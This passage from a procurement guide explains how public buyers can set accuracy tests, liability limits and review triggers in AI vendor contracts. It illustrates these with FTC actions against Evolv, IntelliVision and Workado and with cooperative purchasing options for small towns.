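Neither template contains a minimum accuracy. The EU template's accuracy annex contains only a heading and the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy", while the DC handbook leaves targets to each agency's description of the work. A buyer that signs the EU clauses without completing that annex has a contract for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is as vague as the law. In the commentary *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds little in the accompanying guidance on how to put the clauses into practice. The Commission also offers a light version of the clauses for systems that are not high-risk.

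The county can fill the gap with its own test. It might agree with the vendor that county staff will review 300 random summaries a year. If they find more than three serious errors, the vendor will have 30 days to fix the software, after which the county may cancel. Software with a true error rate of 0.5% would exceed that limit only about 7% of the time, so a vendor with a good product has little to fear. Software with a rate of 3% would exceed it about 98% of the time. With a limit of zero, software with a 0.5% error rate would fail more than three times out of four, and sensible vendors would refuse to sign.

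Vendors may charge more for a firm promise, or reject it because they build on another company's model and can't control how it changes. The county can accept a looser limit in exchange for a lower price or an easier exit. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can lead to long or failed negotiations, and that even a very strict contract is not "a failsafe for managing risk".

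A promise is also worth no more than the county can recover. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of $60,000, the county bears any loss above that. The National Law Review describes a compromise called a supercap, a higher limit for particular kinds of harm, set as a multiple of the ordinary limit. Neither limit should apply to an indemnity, in which the vendor agrees to cover claims by third parties such as an injured family.

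Drafting might take a lawyer two or three days, or less with a template. This step has gone wrong if the final contract lets the vendor's standard terms override everything else, or if it promises accuracy without defining an error. WMATA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms* (2026), the template of Washington's transit authority, has vendors promise testing to ensure that outputs are "fit for purpose", but a buyer still needs to specify the purpose and the test.

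### What schools could do after Evolv's claims

A buyer with no cancellation right of its own may have to wait for a regulator to act. Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered weapons scanners, and many of its customers are schools. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused it of making false claims. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* lists some of them, including that the scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless items and cut staffing costs by 70%. According to the FTC, the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing.

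The proposed settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons and lets certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Some of these schools had therefore been tied to the product for more than two years before they could cancel. Stadiums and other customers did not get this right. FTC Commissioner Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring dissenting statement regarding Evolv*, supported the complaint but not the part of the order that let schools cancel.

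Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reports that Evolv denied wrongdoing. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that customers remained loyal and said the scanners were finding weapons. Their loyalty is some evidence that they were satisfied, but not that the scanners were accurate, because a school notices the weapons a scanner finds and may never learn about those it misses. Customers may also have stayed because replacing the scanners would have taken time and money.

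The FTC announced a similar case a week after Evolv, against IntelliVision, which had allegedly advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. Akin's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* reports that the company agreed to a consent order. In April 2025 the agency announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text that it had claimed was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively. A buyer could have discovered that mismatch in step 1, or by trying the tool on a few dozen of its own documents.

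### Step 6: Decide what will reopen the judgement

The county's test results apply to version 3.0. It should decide before signing which events will make it look again, because later on everyone will be busy and the software will seem to be working:

- **The vendor changes the underlying model.** The county tests the new version on fresh files before staff use it.
- **Someone reports a serious error.** The county looks for the same fault in similar files and asks whether other customers have seen it.
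- **Staff want to use the software for a new purpose or group.** The county goes back to step 1.
- **The vendor stops reporting a figure or changes auditors.** The county asks why.

The templates' triggers may not be enough. The DC addendum gives a vendor up to 30 days after a change to update its FactSheet, during which the county would produce about 500 summaries. The separate notification clause covers AI that the vendor hasn't previously reported, but sets no number of days. The EU clauses, like the AI Act, exempt changes that the vendor planned for, so a vendor could replace the model regularly without having to reassess the system. The county's contract should name a change of model as a trigger and require advance notice. A clause that the General Services Administration, the main US federal purchasing agency, revised in June 2026 would similarly require advance notice of material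 changes to large language model systems, as well as notice of incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup (2026).

Testing 100 new files would take 50 hours and, if all were clean, support a bound of 3%. The county can't add them to the earlier 300, because the software has changed. It can learn more from the same effort by running both versions on the same files and comparing the results. If the vendor changes models four times a year, the tests will take 200 hours, so the county may prefer to stay on one version for a year and test once, though it may then miss improvements and security fixes.

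Some vendors don't offer that choice. In the sample FactSheet in the DC handbook, a customer who declines the yearly update can no longer use the product. The county then needs an affordable way to leave. Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends a short first term, renewals that depend on performance, and a right to terminate within 60 to 90 days, but Kim and Kesari found that the state AI contracts in a national set averaged seven years. Their rule is that a contract can't be renewed without a test.

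The clearest sign of failure at this stage is an empty log. If the vendor has released three updates in a year and the county has recorded no reason for another review, nobody is watching for changes. Another sign is that social workers notice a change in the summaries before the purchasing office hears about it.

### What small buyers can share or delegate

A town with one purchasing officer can't do all this for every product, and it doesn't need to. San José's privacy office sorts requests by risk, approves low-risk ones without further review, and requires a FactSheet and an impact assessment for high-risk ones. By that standard, software that summarises child-protection files should go through the full procedure, but a tool that tidies meeting minutes probably doesn't need to.

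Contracts are the easiest thing for buyers to share. The GovAI Coalition runs an AI Contract Hub for public agencies, which *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub* (Andrews, 2025) describes as a way to streamline their purchases. Many states also buy through cooperative agreements, in which one state negotiates a contract that others can join. This gives small buyers the bargaining power of a large one, but it also spreads mistakes. Kim and Kesari report that more than four out of five contracts in the national set came through a single cooperative programme, so if its contract lacks an accuracy term, dozens of governments may lack one. A town that joins should ask whether it can add its own terms for testing and exit.

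Neighbouring counties can also pool their tests. If ten counties each review 30 files and find no serious errors, they have 300 clean cases, provided they used the same version and the same definition of an error. The result applies to the ten counties as a group. A county that writes many of its notes in Spanish could have a much higher error rate than the others, and its own 30 clean files would support only the claim that its rate is under 10%.

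A town can have a state technology office read security audits and a shared lawyer do the drafting, as long as neither depends on the vendor for business. The town should decide for itself what counts as a serious error and choose the test files, because outsiders don't know its cases as well. Even a small test is worth doing. Reviewing 30 files takes about 15 hours, and if the software makes a serious error in a tenth of all files, the review has a 96% chance of finding at least one such error.
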